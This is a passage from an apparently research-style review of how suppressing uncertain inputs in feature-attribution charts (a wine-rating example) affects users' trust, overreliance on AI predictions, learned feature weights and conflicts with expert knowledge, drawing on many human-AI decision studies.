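The ratings of trust and confidence are the clearest results in the study, but they are weak evidence of whether a display is good. *The Noisy Work of Uncertainty Visualisation Research* (2024), a review of how researchers evaluate displays of uncertainty, warns that using trust as the measure of success can amount to an argument against transparency. If honest error ranges make people trust a conclusion less, a designer who wants trust has a reason to leave them out. According to the review, some chart makers have said they do this.

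The same concern applies to confidence. In *Communicating Uncertainty in AI-Supported Nurse Scheduling* (2026), 16 healthcare professionals used several versions of a forecasting tool. They were significantly more confident when the tool didn't show the forecast's uncertainty. When it did, adding information about how well past forecasts had performed did not significantly restore their confidence. Their confidence was not significantly related to how well they did the task. With only 16 participants, the study could have missed a weak relationship, so this result is a reason for caution but does not prove that confidence is uninformative.

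The nurse-scheduling study found that confidence fell when uncertainty was visible. The wine experiment differs slightly, because its gain in confidence with Suppress was relative to Baseline, which has no error ranges on its scores either. Something other than removing visible ranges must therefore have made people more confident, possibly the new bars, the new total or the instruction.

People can also be wrong about how well they understand a system. In *Perceived System Predictability*, participants became worse at predicting a system's behaviour as the researchers added noise, but still rated it as equally predictable. A questionnaire about the wine system could similarly miss a loss of understanding caused by suppressed scores.

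Researchers can avoid some of these problems by measuring behaviour. *Improving understanding and trust in AI* (2026) studied counterfactual explanations, which describe how an input would have to differ for the system to give another answer. It measured "demonstrated trust", meaning how far people relied on the system. Explanations that gave an interval of values increased reliance compared with no explanation, but the increase from single-value explanations was not significant. The effect of the intervals disappeared when the researchers hid key features from participants.

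That last result suggests that an effect on reliance can depend on how much other information people have, which is relevant to suppression. The wine experiment used five properties, three of them without error, so participants always had exact readings to rely on. If only one of the five were exact, users might trust a suppressed explanation less, since it would attribute nearly everything to that property.

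However, reliance does not show whether people understand the explanation. Users need only the rating to accept or reject a wine, so they could get every answer right while badly misjudging alcohol's effect. *CoAX* (2026), which studies how people interpret feature attributions, instead asks participants to estimate what the AI will predict and includes questions to check whether they can read the bars.

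Such a test would be particularly informative for suppression. It could ask users how much the system's rating would rise if a wine had one percentage point more alcohol. In the running example, the right answer is 3 points, but the suppressed weight implies about 1.6. If people who saw the Suppress display trusted the system more but gave worse answers to this question, suppression would have increased their trust while reducing their understanding.

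### Later research

No one appears to have replicated the wine experiment, so its results on trust, confidence and decisions come from one set of participants, one predictor and one topic in which few people are likely to be experts. Five years after the experiment, a review by Förster and colleagues still found little empirical evidence on how uncertainty, communicated or not, affects users' trust, reliance and decisions.

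The closest later study is probably *Why not both?* (2025), which had 120 participants across four conditions. It examined whether combining explanations with uncertainty estimates improves human-AI collaboration, and how people's self-confidence affects their reliance on the AI. But it used the model's uncertainty about its predictions, whereas the wine experiment dealt with errors in individual inputs.

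Förster and colleagues also cite the wine experiment as an example of research limited to short-term effects. Each participant made only 30 decisions, which left very little time to learn how the system behaves. Someone who uses a display for months will eventually discover wrong ratings, perhaps when customers complain or a laboratory repeats a measurement. Users who trusted the system because its bars looked tidy may then lose that trust, especially if they learn that the doubtful reading caused the error and that the display had made it look unimportant. Experienced users might also learn to allow for the adjustment, as drivers do with a speedometer that always reads slightly high.

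## When suppressed uncertainty leads users to follow wrong predictions

Suppose a wine deserves 49 points, but the winery's meter reads its alcohol 0.6 percentage points too high. As in the earlier example, this adds 1.8 points, so the predictor rates the wine 50.8 and the advice is to accept. On a Baseline chart, an inspector may notice that the longest bar belongs to alcohol, whose reading is doubtful, and measure it again. On a Suppress chart, that bar is about half as long, so if the total is still above 50, the inspector has less reason to suspect the meter.

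When the display shows less uncertainty, users feel more confident. They then check less and accept more ratings, whether or not the ratings are right.

The wine experiment supports the early steps. Besides accepting or rejecting each wine, participants estimated its score and gave a plus-or-minus range. Wang and colleagues compared these ranges with the system's range for its unsuppressed rating. Participants' ranges were 1.21 times as wide as the system's with Baseline and 0.97 times as wide with Suppress. With Suppress, their estimates were not significantly closer to the wines' true scores than with Baseline, although they made more correct decisions to accept or reject.

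Nobody measured how carefully participants checked the ratings, but interviews with 12 other people give some hints. One interviewee preferred ShowSuppress to Show because she no longer had to pay attention to the uncertain readings, saying, "I just assume the system already accounts for it". Another thought suppression would "eliminate the uncertainty" in the measurements, but it leaves the readings as wrong as before.

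The experiment could not test whether suppressing uncertainty leads users to follow wrong predictions, because every rating in it was correct. Wang and colleagues left wrong predictions to future work. They argued that people need feedback over many trials to learn when a system deserves trust, and that lay users rarely spot its errors without feedback. No later experiment appears to have tested this effect of suppression. The studies below include wrong outputs but did not test suppression, so they are relevant only by analogy.

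### When following the system more often lowers accuracy

Extra trust does damage only if users would have done better without it. Suppose a new display leads users to hand over an additional share Δ of their decisions to the system, and that they do so equally often whether it is right or wrong. If *p* is the system's accuracy on those decisions and *q* is the accuracy users would have had by themselves, overall accuracy changes by

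$$\Delta\,(p-q)$$

With Δ = 0.2, *p* = 0.6 and *q* = 0.7, accuracy falls by two percentage points. If the system is always right, *p* is 1 and accuracy improves whenever users follow the system more often, unless they would have been right anyway.

A loss of two points sounds minor, but it can hide a large rise in overreliance. Suppose there are only two choices, as with the wines, and the users' own mistakes are unrelated to the system's. The same example then looks like this:

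| | Before | After |
|---|---|---|
| Users agree with right predictions | 70% | 76% |
| Users agree with wrong predictions | 30% | 44% |
| Correct decisions | 70% | 68% |

An experiment with only right predictions would measure the first row and report an improvement.

Applying this to the wine experiment takes some guesswork. Agreement with right ratings rose from 84% to about 93%. If this happened because participants handed over more decisions, they must have handed over about 54% of them. Nobody knows how often they would have followed wrong ratings with Baseline, but if it was 60% of the time, the same shift would have raised that to a little over 80%. That increase would cancel the benefit of suppression for a system that is right about 70% of the time. The rough calculation in the previous section was more favorable to suppression because it assumed that agreement with right and wrong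 ratings would rise equally.

Both *p* and *q* refer to the decisions that the display changes. These may be harder than average because suppression acts on cases with doubtful readings, where the system is most likely to be wrong. For a wine that should be rated 51, the alcohol error alone reduces the chance of a correct rating to about 71%, however good the system is on other wines.

What users can do instead of following the prediction matters just as much. An inspector who has only the same faulty reading will rarely beat the system, and so loses little by following it. But if the inspector can take a second, equally noisy reading and average the two, the chance of a correct rating for this wine rises to about 78%. A display that discourages the second reading therefore lowers accuracy on such wines by 7 percentage points. Participants in the wine experiment could not remeasure or taste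 the wines, so the study left out the checks that suppression is most likely to discourage.

### Convincing explanations for wrong answers

Kim, Vaughan and colleagues (2025), in *Fostering Appropriate Reliance on Large Language Models*, asked 308 people eight factual questions with two possible answers each, such as whether more than two thirds of South America's population live in Brazil. For each question, participants saw a response from a fictional language model called Theta, which was right four times and wrong four times. Some responses included an explanation, links to three sources, or both. Participants received no feedback on their answers.

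An explanation here was a passage of supporting details, which need not describe how the model reached its answer. Such a passage is quite different from a bar chart, but like suppressing uncertainty, adding one can make an output look better supported without making it more accurate.

| Response | Agreement with right answers | Agreement with wrong answers | Correct overall |
|---|---|---|---|
| Answer only | 67.2% | 78.2% | 44.5% |
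| With explanation | 78.2% | 82.8% | 47.7% |
| With sources | 73.4% | 68.2% | 52.6% |
| With both | 79.9% | 76.9% | 51.5% |

The last column is the average of participants' accuracy on questions Theta got right and their accuracy on questions it got wrong. When people saw only the answer, they agreed more with wrong answers than with right ones because Kim and colleagues deliberately picked questions that most people in a pilot study had got wrong, so the wrong answers tended to sound more plausible.

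Explanations increased agreement with both right and wrong answers. The increase looks larger for right answers, but Kim and colleagues reported no significant difference, so explanations may have increased agreement equally in both cases. Overall accuracy did not fall, even though overreliance rose. That fits the formula above, since a model that is right half the time is at least as accurate as people who would get most of these questions wrong on their own. The same explanations could harm users who know the subject.

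The study also found that when Theta was wrong and gave no sources, an explanation raised people's confidence in their answers from 4.92 to 5.47 on a seven-point scale. The share who wanted to ask a follow-up question fell from 65% to 28%. Some may have found what they wanted to know in the explanation, but they were less likely to ask a question that might have exposed the error. When sources were available, people clicked on them slightly less often if there was an explanation, although this difference was only marginally significant.

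Sources reduced agreement with wrong answers by 10 percentage points, even though 189 of the 308 participants never clicked on one. When Theta was wrong, participants answered correctly 24% of the time without clicking on a source and 37% of the time after clicking on one, so most answers were still wrong even after a click. The sources may not explain all of this difference, because careful people may click more.

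Some of the wrong explanations happened to contradict themselves. In the one about Brazil, Theta answered yes but put the country's population at about 213 million and the continent's at about 430 million, which makes Brazil's share roughly half. People agreed with 70% of the wrong answers that came with a contradictory explanation and 83% of those with a consistent one. Only three questions had contradictions, so the questions may account for part of the gap. Still, 19 participants wrote that they disagreed with Theta because its responses were contradictory.

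A large score for a badly measured input is a similar warning sign, because the prediction then depends heavily on a number that may be wrong. Suppression shrinks the score but doesn't change the prediction.

### Trust among doctors and sleep experts

In *Adjust for Trust*, Srinivasan and Thomason (2026) tracked how people's trust in an assistant changes as they use it. Participants worked through 30 problems in a row. For each one, they gave an answer, saw the assistant's answer and stated confidence, and could then change their own answer. Afterward, they learned the correct answer and rated their trust in the assistant from 0 to 10. Doctors diagnosed patients from lists of symptoms, while other participants, all with a university degree, answered school science questions.

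In this study, participants and their assistants were so close in accuracy that a small change in the assistant's accuracy determines whether following it more often helps or hurts. Without help, doctors were right 74% of the time and the other participants 67%. The doctors' assistant was right 71% of the time, and the others had one that was right either 71% or 64% of the time. If users indiscriminately let the assistant make another fifth of their decisions, the doctors would lose 0.6 percentage points of accuracy. The others would gain 0.8 points with the better assistant and lose 0.6 with the worse one. All of them would also miss the larger benefit of following the assistant only when it is right.

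When doctors' first diagnosis differed from the assistant's, they switched to its wrong diagnoses 26% of the time if their trust was high and 8% of the time if it was lower. But doctors with low trust also rejected 68% of the assistant's correct diagnoses in these cases, compared with 40% when trust was higher.

These comparisons don't prove that trust caused the mistakes, because Srinivasan and Thomason did not randomly assign trust levels. A doctor who finds the cases difficult may both trust the assistant more and make more errors.

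Their later experiments did assign the display at random. Some participants saw a "counter-explanation", one or two reasons why the assistant might be wrong, whenever their trust was above 8. This reduced overreliance at high trust by 10% to 23%, and final decisions became more accurate. Showing a counter-explanation every time helped less. With the overconfident assistant, highly trusting users who always saw a counter-explanation did worse than those who never saw one, perhaps because they stopped reading the counter-explanations closely.

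A ten-second pause before the final decision also reduced misplaced reliance among highly trusting users, although it gave them no new information. Haste therefore seems to be part of the problem. In the wine experiment, people took no longer with Suppress than with Baseline, even though Suppress gave them two versions of the scores to compare.

Suppression removes a reason for doubt for all users, including those who already trust the system too much, whereas counter-explanations add one when users seem to doubt too little. The trust ratings in the two studies are not comparable, so they cannot be used to calculate how much overreliance suppression would cause by increasing trust.

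#### Professional sleep scorers

The most realistic test comes from sleep medicine, where experts mark "arousals", brief disruptions of sleep, on overnight recordings. In *Assessing the Real-World Utility of Explainable AI for Arousal Diagnostics* (Kraft, Theissler and colleagues, 2025), eight professional scorers worked without help, with an AI that only marked suspected arousals, and with an AI that also displayed its confidence and the signals behind each mark. On a ten-point scale, their trust averaged 8.8 for the AI with explanations, 7.3 for the AI without them, and 8.4 for their own manual scoring.

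To test whether the AI helped, Kraft and colleagues let the scorers revise their manual marks after seeing its suggestions, then compared the results with a consensus built mostly from the experts' unaided marks. Across all eight scorers, missed arousals fell from 201 to 100, but false marks rose from 451 to 724. The average score on a measure that balances both kinds of error was 0.57 with or without help. The scorers added many marks and deleted few, and Kraft and colleagues concluded that the scorers could not reliably tell the AI's correct suggestions from its incorrect ones.

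One scorer accounted for 80 of the additional false marks. This person said the AI had marked arousals with 95% accuracy, but only 35% of its marks on these recordings matched the consensus. In a later session, the same scorer looked only at the places the AI had marked. This is a clear example of a user trusting an AI instead of checking its work, though one case is little evidence of how common this is.

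It is less clear that the group as a whole relied too much on the AI. The experts disagreed so much that it is hard to say which marks were false. The AI's suggestions look misleading when judged against a consensus built from the experts' unaided work, but that standard favours unaided work. When judged against the clinical annotations from which the AI had learned, its help raised the experts' average score from 0.42 to 0.56.

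Scorers took roughly twice as long in sessions with explanations, partly because the study required them to engage with the explanations. When they revised their own marks, they also came closer to the clinical annotations with the explained AI than with the unexplained one. Higher trust can therefore accompany more checking if the display gives people something to check. A suppressed chart may raise trust in a less useful way, because it makes the main source of error look less important.

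### Learning the wrong weights

Suppression could also affect decisions users later make without the system. Bauer, von Zahn and Hinz (2021), in *Expl(AI)ned*, had 607 people decide whether to invest money with borrowers who might not repay it. Participants saw ten characteristics of each borrower, such as patience and competitiveness. They first judged ten borrowers without help, then 20 others with predictions from an AI that was right about 70% of the time, and finally the original ten again without help. About half also saw LIME scores for each prediction, shown as red and green bars.

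LIME's scores were largest for competitiveness, followed by patience and gender, and participants who saw the bars gave all three more weight. For example, a one-standard-deviation difference in competitiveness changed their likelihood of investing by 7.9 percentage points more than it would have without the bars. When they judged the first ten borrowers again, without the AI or the bars, the influence of competitiveness was still 5.2 points greater than at the start.

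If people learn weights from ordinary LIME scores, they could presumably learn them from suppressed scores too. In the running example, the predictor adds 3 points per percentage point of alcohol, but the suppressed score implies only about 1.6. An inspector might learn the lower figure and know that the system rates a certain wine at 51. If another batch is identical except that it has half a percentage point less alcohol, measured exactly, the system would rate it 49.5 and advise rejecting it. The inspector, working without the system, would estimate 50.2 and accept it.

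The lower weight can be a sensible guide to wines whose alcohol readings are equally unreliable. But people may well remember that alcohol matters little and forget that the reason was a poor meter. If the winery then buys a better meter, these people will underrate its readings.

Wang and colleagues recognise that some users may wrongly conclude that a suppressed input hardly affects the predictor. One interviewee was comfortable with an alcohol score that had shrunk almost to zero, because alcohol was so uncertain that they would not use it to decide anyway. This may have been reasonable for that wine, but the predictor was still using alcohol.

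The investment study suggests that users who trust the AI are most at risk. The lasting changes appeared mainly in these users, defined as people who guessed it was right at least 75% of the time. Suppressing uncertainty could therefore make users more willing to learn from the scores while making the scores a worse guide to the predictor.

Strong existing beliefs offered some protection. LIME gave low scores to agreeableness, which participants had considered very important. They relied on it less while the bars were visible, but returned to their original view afterwards. An experienced winemaker may similarly keep a firm opinion about alcohol, while a trainee has less prior knowledge to rely on. Neither group in the investment study learned whether its decisions had paid off, so the study cannot show how quickly experience would correct a mistaken belief.

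### Explanations that make errors easier to find

Explanations do not always make people more likely to follow predictions. In the investment study, participants overrode 27.8% of the predictions that came with LIME scores and 22.6% of those without. Bauer and colleagues write in one sentence that explanations made people more likely to "rubberstamp" predictions, but these figures show the opposite. They found no significant difference in how accurate the two groups believed the AI to be. The LIME bars seem to have drawn participants' attention away from the prediction and towards the borrower. However, the override rates combine right and wrong predictions, so they don't show whether participants became better at rejecting the wrong ones.

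*Explanations Can Reduce Overreliance on AI Systems During Decision-Making* (2022) proposes that people weigh effort against benefit when choosing whether to accept the AI's answer, do the task themselves, or use the explanation to verify the answer. Explanations should therefore reduce overreliance when they make checking much easier. If reading the explanation takes as much effort as doing the task, people have no new reason to check, and overreliance should stay about the same.

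This theory can explain some of the mixed results. The sources in Kim and colleagues' study gave people outside evidence to compare with the answer, and a contradictory explanation revealed a problem even without such evidence. A fluent, consistent explanation of a wrong answer gave them neither outside evidence nor a contradiction to notice. The theory doesn't explain everything, though, since most participants had sources one click away and never opened them.

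Evidence from skilled users is also encouraging. *AI, Take the Wheel* (Gor, Sung and colleagues, 2026) studied 23 experienced trivia players who competed in teams with AI partners. The players agreed on an answer, saw two AIs' suggestions and explanations, and then gave a final answer. They missed useful help in 3.9% of opportunities and let the AI mislead them in only 1.7%. Explanations that cited specific clues from the question helped players abandon their own wrong answers 12% more often.

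That last result concerns under-reliance, because the players were abandoning their own wrong answers, not rejecting the AI's. Gor and colleagues also found that coherent reasoning was a sign that the AI was right, but players put too much trust in explanations that superficially resembled the question or contained quotations. The players were experts who committed to an answer before seeing the AI's, which probably made them harder to mislead than an inspector who sees the rating first.

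By this theory, suppression could make checking either harder or easier. When an unsuppressed chart gives the longest bar to the least reliable reading, users can see that measuring that input again would be an easy and useful check. Suppression makes this harder to see because the exact inputs may have the longest bars instead. Users can still see which readings are uncertain, but they have to work out for themselves how much the rating depends on them.

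A user who can switch between the original and suppressed ratings can check one against the other. If a wine has an original rating of 49.8 and a suppressed rating of 50.1, the advice depends on how much the user trusts the doubtful readings, and the disagreement is a good reason to measure again. Participants in the wine experiment could compare the ratings by moving the mouse over the chart. Their estimates tended to be closer to the suppressed rating than the original, which suggests that they treated the suppressed rating as a correction rather than a warning.

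## When re-attributed scores contradict what users know

Wang and colleagues interviewed 12 people, who had a table of basic wine knowledge to compare with the charts. According to the table, more alcohol, up to about 14%, generally makes a wine better, while more sulphites or vinegar taint makes it worse. Some interviewees noticed scores that didn't match the table.

One interviewee saw suppression shrink a wine's alcohol score from −6.1 to −0.1, even though the alcohol reading was "quite far away from the reading of good wine". Another interviewee, who was probably looking at the same wine, read out the original scores for the other four properties as +0.3, +0.9, +1.1 and −1.3. With alcohol at −6.1, these give a rating of 44.9, a clear rejection. If only the alcohol score changed, the rating would rise to 50.9 and the advice would be to accept. Suppression also changes the other scores,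 so the suppressed rating may have been different, but the chart no longer showed the main reason for rejecting the wine.

Alcohol kept less than 2% of its score, compared with the 80% expected at the reference value of λ. A cut this large is unusual and would require a λ about 240 times the reference value, unless the neighbourhood was very narrow. Weaker suppression might have left a score that this person could accept.

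Interviewees also questioned unsuppressed scores. One thought an alcohol score of −2.1 should have been about −2.8 because the wine had so little alcohol. Another found the scores generally too small until Wang and colleagues explained that they had chosen borderline wines. A third expected a positive score for a wine with little vinegar taint but saw −0.1. Her display showed an uncertainty of ±1.0, so she decided that the true score could be positive and raised her estimate of the wine by one point.

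The table may have caused some of these objections. Wang and colleagues based it on the average relationship between each property and the rating, and a single wine can differ from that average without any fault in the system. An experienced winemaker would know more of these exceptions, but might also hold firmer opinions than someone who has just read a table.

### Three kinds of conflict

Suppression can directly make a score too small for an extreme reading, as the alcohol score of −0.1 was. If it removes the same share of every alcohol score, the scores for the most extreme readings lose the most points, so the mismatch is easiest to notice where alcohol matters most.

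A score can also have the wrong sign. In the earlier two-input example, suppression reversed the sign of the score for an exactly measured input that was correlated with an uncertain one. This is probably the most jarring conflict, because even beginners know that vinegar is bad for wine, while few people could say how many points a gram of it should subtract.

Finally, a minor input can become important, as sulphites did when they moved from third place to first in the wine display. A winemaker who thinks of sulphites mainly as a preservative may wonder why they are now the main reason for a good rating.

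All three conflicts can have other causes, and the bars look the same either way.

| What the user sees | How suppression causes it | What else could cause it |
|---|---|---|
| A small score for an extreme reading | The penalty shrinks the score of a badly measured input | The predictor underrates the input |
| A score with the wrong sign | An exact input takes over part of a correlated input's effect | The predictor learned a coincidence, or this case is an exception to the rule |
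| A large score for a minor input | An exact input stands in for an uncertain one | The predictor relies on something irrelevant, or on a real pattern that the user doesn't know about |

### What users take a score to mean

Suppose two wineries test the same wine and both get an alcohol reading of 9%, one with a laboratory instrument and the other with a cheap meter. An ordinary explanation gives alcohol the same score in both cases. A suppressed explanation gives it a large negative score for the laboratory reading and a small negative score for the meter reading, only because the instruments differ.

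Someone who reads the scores as facts about the wine would conclude that low alcohol is a serious fault at one winery but trivial at the other. At least one interviewee seems to have read them this way. She understood that the system had moved the scores for alcohol and vinegar taint towards zero, and inferred that these properties "won't affect the wine quality".

A bar close to zero on an ordinary chart suggests that the wine is about average in that property or that the property hardly matters, but on a suppressed chart it may only mean that the winery has a poor measurement. The interviewee who objected to the score of −0.1 apparently took it to mean that the system had rated the alcohol reading as acceptable.

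Clinicians also apply what they learn about a model to the patient. Brown, Oguss and colleagues (2026), in *How Best to Explain Machine Learning Models to Clinicians*, showed 39 nurses and physicians five synthetic patient cases that a neural network had flagged as high-risk. Participants ranked the five features they thought best indicated the danger, then saw explanations of the network's prediction and could revise their rankings. All three types of explanation influenced which features they considered important, and feature attributions had the most significant effect.

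This can be sensible, because the network had learned from more than 284,000 hospital admissions, which may contain patterns that no individual nurse has seen. But Brown and colleagues used ordinary attributions, with no scores suppressed. If a designer suppressed the score of an unreliable oxygen reading, clinicians might move oxygen down their list of concerns when they should measure it again.

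### Doctors, students and chest X-rays

In *Is Ignorance Bliss?*, Han, Ektefaie and colleagues (2023) tested how faithfulness and alignment each affect trust. They asked 22 computer science students and 22 doctors to imagine helping an organisation decide which image-recognition models to recommend. For each model, participants saw an image, a heatmap of the regions that supposedly mattered to the prediction, and an "F-score" for the heatmap's faithfulness. The F-score is the share of slightly altered inputs for which the explanation and the model give the same or similar outputs.

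Han and colleagues invented the models and drew the heatmaps themselves, so they could pair a very high or very low F-score, such as 0.95 or 0.05, with a heatmap that marked either the relevant part of the image or an irrelevant one. They told participants that every model was 97% accurate. Participants rated the models on a five-point scale from reject (−2) to recommend (+2).

In the main task, the models distinguished pneumonia from a collapsed lung on chest X-rays, which doctors can do and most students cannot. The other two tasks used butterflies, so that the researchers could control who the experts were. They taught only the students to tell male monarchs from females, and taught both groups to tell monarchs from a similar species, the viceroy. They analysed experts' answers only from people who had classified all four images in a task correctly by themselves.

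The table gives the average change in trust for the two tasks in which one group knew more than the other. An asterisk marks the differences that Han and colleagues counted as significant.

| Participants and task | Relevant instead of irrelevant heatmap, high F-score | Relevant instead of irrelevant heatmap, low F-score | High instead of low F-score, relevant heatmap | High instead of low F-score, irrelevant heatmap |
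|---|---|---|---|---|
| Doctors, X-rays | +1.81* | +1.11* | +0.82 | +0.11 |
| Students, X-rays | +0.23 | 0 | +0.32 | +0.09 |
| Students taught about butterflies | +1.50* | +1.05* | +0.50 | +0.05 |
| Doctors not taught about butterflies | −0.10 | +0.25 | +0.45 | +0.80* |

Doctors trusted an X-ray model much more when the heatmap agreed with their medical knowledge, by 1.81 points if the heatmap was faithful and 1.11 points if it was not. Faithfulness itself made no significant difference to their trust.

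It would be too strong to say that the doctors ignored faithfulness, though. When the heatmap was relevant, a high F-score raised their trust by 0.82 points, with a p-value of .0026. Han and colleagues ran 36 tests, and dividing the usual threshold of .05 by 36 gives .0014, so this result only just missed. (The paper prints the threshold as .0001, but some of the results it counts as significant would fail that.)

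The conclusion about laypeople is weaker. Han and colleagues write that laypeople base their trust on faithfulness, but only one of the four relevant comparisons was significant, and it involved doctors looking at butterfly images. The students' trust in the X-ray models hardly changed with either factor. One student explained using the F-score because "I didn't know whether what it highlighted was correct", which fits the theory, but there is little quantitative evidence for it.

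Han and colleagues describe the doctors' behaviour as a cognitive bias, but only the change of 1.11 points is clearly a mistake. A faithful heatmap that marks the wrong part of an X-ray is a good reason to reject a model. An unfaithful heatmap is hardly evidence about the model, so the area it marks should ideally make no difference to the doctors.

Suppression can lead to the same mistake: a doctor may reject a sound model because a suppressed score contradicts what they know, even though the contradiction comes only from a noisy instrument. An ordinary suppressed chart doesn't include an F-score that could help prevent this. Adding one might not help much, since one doctor in the study considered the heatmap "more important than any F value stats".

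People can react this way without years of training. Among participants who had just learned to tell the butterflies apart, a relevant heatmap raised trust by 0.95 to 1.63 points in every comparison. Newcomers at a winery may therefore judge the scores by what they have just learned. The study is a limited guide to wine charts, however, because its heatmaps had unusually clear-cut faults and participants decided whether to recommend a model rather than whether to follow a single prediction.

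Experts also disagree about what counts as a conflict. In *A Human-Centric Approach to Explainable AI for Personalized Education* (2025), 21 educators compared explanations of a model that predicted whether students would pass a course. They trusted explanations that matched their own beliefs about why students succeed, and their choices differed because their beliefs did. Only three preferred the same explanation method for both courses they looked at. Winemakers may likewise disagree about whether a re-attributed score makes sense.

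### When a conflict changes the decision

In *Understanding the Role of Human Intuition on Reliance in Human-AI Decision-Making*, Chen, Liao and colleagues (2023) studied what people do with such conflicts in individual decisions. They asked 26 people to judge either whether someone earned more than $50,000 a year or which of five professions a short biography described. Participants first made 16 decisions alone, then made them again with an AI's predictions while thinking aloud. The second time, they saw LIME scores for half of the decisions and two similar past cases, with the AI's predictions and the correct answers, for the other half. The AI was right in 10 of the 16 cases.

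People overrode the AI when they already had a strong opinion about the answer, when they disagreed with how the explanation treated a feature, or when they saw signs that the prediction was unreliable. Disagreements about features led to both corrections and new mistakes. In 47 of the decisions with LIME scores, the participant's first answer, given without the AI, and the AI's prediction were both wrong. Participants corrected three of these, each time because they disagreed with a feature's weight. In another 95 decisions, both were right, but participants switched to a wrong answer in six, mainly because they objected to something in the scores.

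Both rates are about 6%, so in this small sample a conflict was about as likely to make a user abandon a shared right answer as to correct a shared wrong one. There were more shared right answers to abandon than wrong ones to correct, as there would be with any reasonably accurate system. When users saw similar cases instead of scores, nobody abandoned a shared right answer.

Some objections were minor. One participant complained that the weight for occupation was "not high enough", much like the interviewee who wanted −2.8 for alcohol instead of −2.1. Chen and colleagues suggest that people may know which features matter without being able to put precise numbers on them. An objection to the size of a score is therefore weak evidence against a prediction, and suppression changes the size of many scores.

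People don't always reject a prediction when its explanation conflicts with what they know. In ten decisions about biographies, participants who had been right on their own then followed a wrong prediction shown with LIME scores. In four of these, they followed the AI even though they disagreed with the explanation. The participants were not experts in either task, and most had experience with machine learning, so winemakers or doctors might respond differently. *When Reasoning looks like Hidden Understanding* (2026) notes that almost all types of explanation affect how much weight clinicians give to an AI's advice, without necessarily helping them tell good advice from bad.

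### Surprising scores that are correct

Sometimes the model and the explanation are both fine, but the user lacks context. Qu, Arguello and Wang (2024) studied this in *Why is “Problems” Predictive of Positive Sentiment?*, using models that classify Amazon reviews as positive or negative. The word "problems" predicted a positive review, because satisfied customers write things like "no more problems". The word "fit" predicted a negative review of car parts, because people mention fit mostly when a part doesn't fit.

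Qu and colleagues showed 300 people words like these and asked which kind of review each word indicated and whether an AI should treat it as strong evidence. Every word was useful to the model, since removing it made the predictions significantly worse. Without help, participants identified the right kind of review only 50% of the time, no better than guessing. They both identified the right kind and accepted the word as strong evidence in only 25% of cases. A user who rejected every surprising score would therefore discard a lot of good evidence.

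Other participants saw a pie chart of how often the word appeared in positive and negative reviews, example reviews, or common phrases containing the word. Those who saw only the pie chart gave more correct answers, but they were not significantly better at describing how reviewers used the word and did not find the system more understandable or trustworthy. Combining the pie chart with examples or phrases worked best. Qu and colleagues warn that numbers alone may lead people to accept a model's behaviour superficially.

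Re-attributed scores are harder to justify with examples. Example reviews show a real reason why "problems" is a good sign. But if sulphites get a high score because they are standing in for alcohol, example wines would show only that wines with more sulphites tend to be better, and a user could easily conclude that sulphites improve the wine. A pie chart of good and bad wines doesn't show the correlation with alcohol or the poor alcohol meter, which are both part of the reason for the score.

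### A useful warning or a false alarm

The best reason to take conflicts seriously is that they can expose faults that accuracy figures miss, as they did with the text classifier that relied on the word "Posting". In *On Aligning Prediction Models with Clinical Experiential Learning*, for example, Vallon, Overman and colleagues (2025) trained models on data from 85,432 men treated for prostate cancer to predict who would be alive ten years later. In two types of model, the predicted chance of survival rose at some point as the cancer stage advanced, with everything else held fixed.

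Vallon and colleagues surveyed clinicians about which features should push the prediction in only one direction, and built the answers into the model as constraints. The constrained model performed about as well as the original, so the original had gained little or no accuracy by contradicting what clinicians expect. They also showed clinicians how each model reached its predictions for individual patients. The more the models differed on a patient, the more easily clinicians could see a difference in medical terms.

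That last result raises a concern about suppression, because if the cancer stage came from an unreliable scan, suppression would shrink its score and make the faulty pattern harder to spot.

However, a conflict doesn't prove that a prediction is wrong. *Bridging AI and Clinical Reasoning* (2026) observes that the reasoning behind AI predictions often diverges from that of experienced clinicians, and that clinicians can find the AI's reasoning hard to assess even when the prediction is correct. In the wine experiment, every rating was correct, so rejecting one because of an odd score would always have been a mistake.

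Suppressing uncertainty can remove some false alarms. If a meter reads a strong wine as a weak one, the original chart may show a long negative bar for alcohol that makes no sense to anyone who has tasted the wine. Suppression shortens the bar, but this also weakens the clearest sign that the meter was wrong.

Suppose, for illustration, that 100 of 1,000 wine ratings are wrong, and users notice a conflict in 40 of the wrong ratings and 90 of the right ones. A rating with a conflict then has a 31% chance of being wrong, about three times the average. This justifies checking the wine, but rejecting it unchecked would still be a mistake more often than not. Now suppose suppression hides half of the conflicts in wrong ratings and adds 90 new ones to right ratings. Only 20 of the 200 conflicts, or 10%, then involve a wrong rating. That is the same as the error rate for all ratings, so noticing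 a conflict no longer helps users identify wrong ones.

### False agreement

Suppression can also make a faulty predictor look sensible. The table shows how the two-input example could look to a winemaker who believes that sulphites make wine worse, as listed in the knowledge table. The weight and penalty for alcohol are the same as before.

| Predictor's weight for sulphites | Correlation with alcohol | Suppressed weight | What the winemaker sees |
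|---|---|---|---|
| −0.3 | +0.5 | +0.27 | A conflict, although the predictor agrees with the winemaker |
| +0.3 | −0.5 | −0.27 | Agreement, although the predictor treats sulphites as an improvement |

The winemaker may complain about the first chart, and someone can then investigate and find the cause, but nobody is likely to complain about the second.

Suppressing an uncertain score could also hide a problem with a laboratory test. *Putting the I in AML*, a 2026 review of machine learning in acute myeloid leukaemia, discusses a model that relies heavily on CD33, a marker on blood cells. The model might be responding to real biology or to an artefact of the staining process, and the review argues that only a specialist who knows the disease can tell which. A long bar for CD33 in the explanation would prompt the specialist to check. If a designer knew that the staining was unreliable and suppressed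 the score, better-measured and perhaps more familiar features could take its place. The explanation would then fit textbook knowledge better, but the model would still rely on the CD33 measurement.

Researchers often treat agreement between attributions and expert knowledge as a good sign. *Interpretable detection of left ventricular hypertrophy using commercial ECG features*, which describes a model that detects thickened heart muscle, calls such agreement "reassuring". That may well be justified for ordinary attributions, but the agreement would be weaker evidence if suppression had helped produce it.

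*Clinical and Behavioral Determinants of Type 2 Diabetes Remission After Bariatric Surgery* is more cautious about its attributions, even though five clinicians rated them highly for fitting clinical experience. It warns that the rankings describe one model, may be sensitive to the sample, and are not definitive evidence of a stable biological hierarchy.

Users can be misled by explanations they agree with. In 18 decisions in Chen and colleagues' study, participants had been right alone but then followed a wrong prediction shown with LIME scores. In six of these, they followed the AI because they found the explanation agreeable, and in three of the six they had looked at only some of the features. People can also find reasons to agree. One participant saw that the AI had predicted "professor" from medical words, decided that the person could be a professor of medicine, and accepted the prediction.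 Qu and colleagues cite an earlier experiment in which researchers highlighted random words in reviews as if they were predictive, and participants made up reasons why those words mattered. Some users would presumably find reasons for re-attributed scores too.

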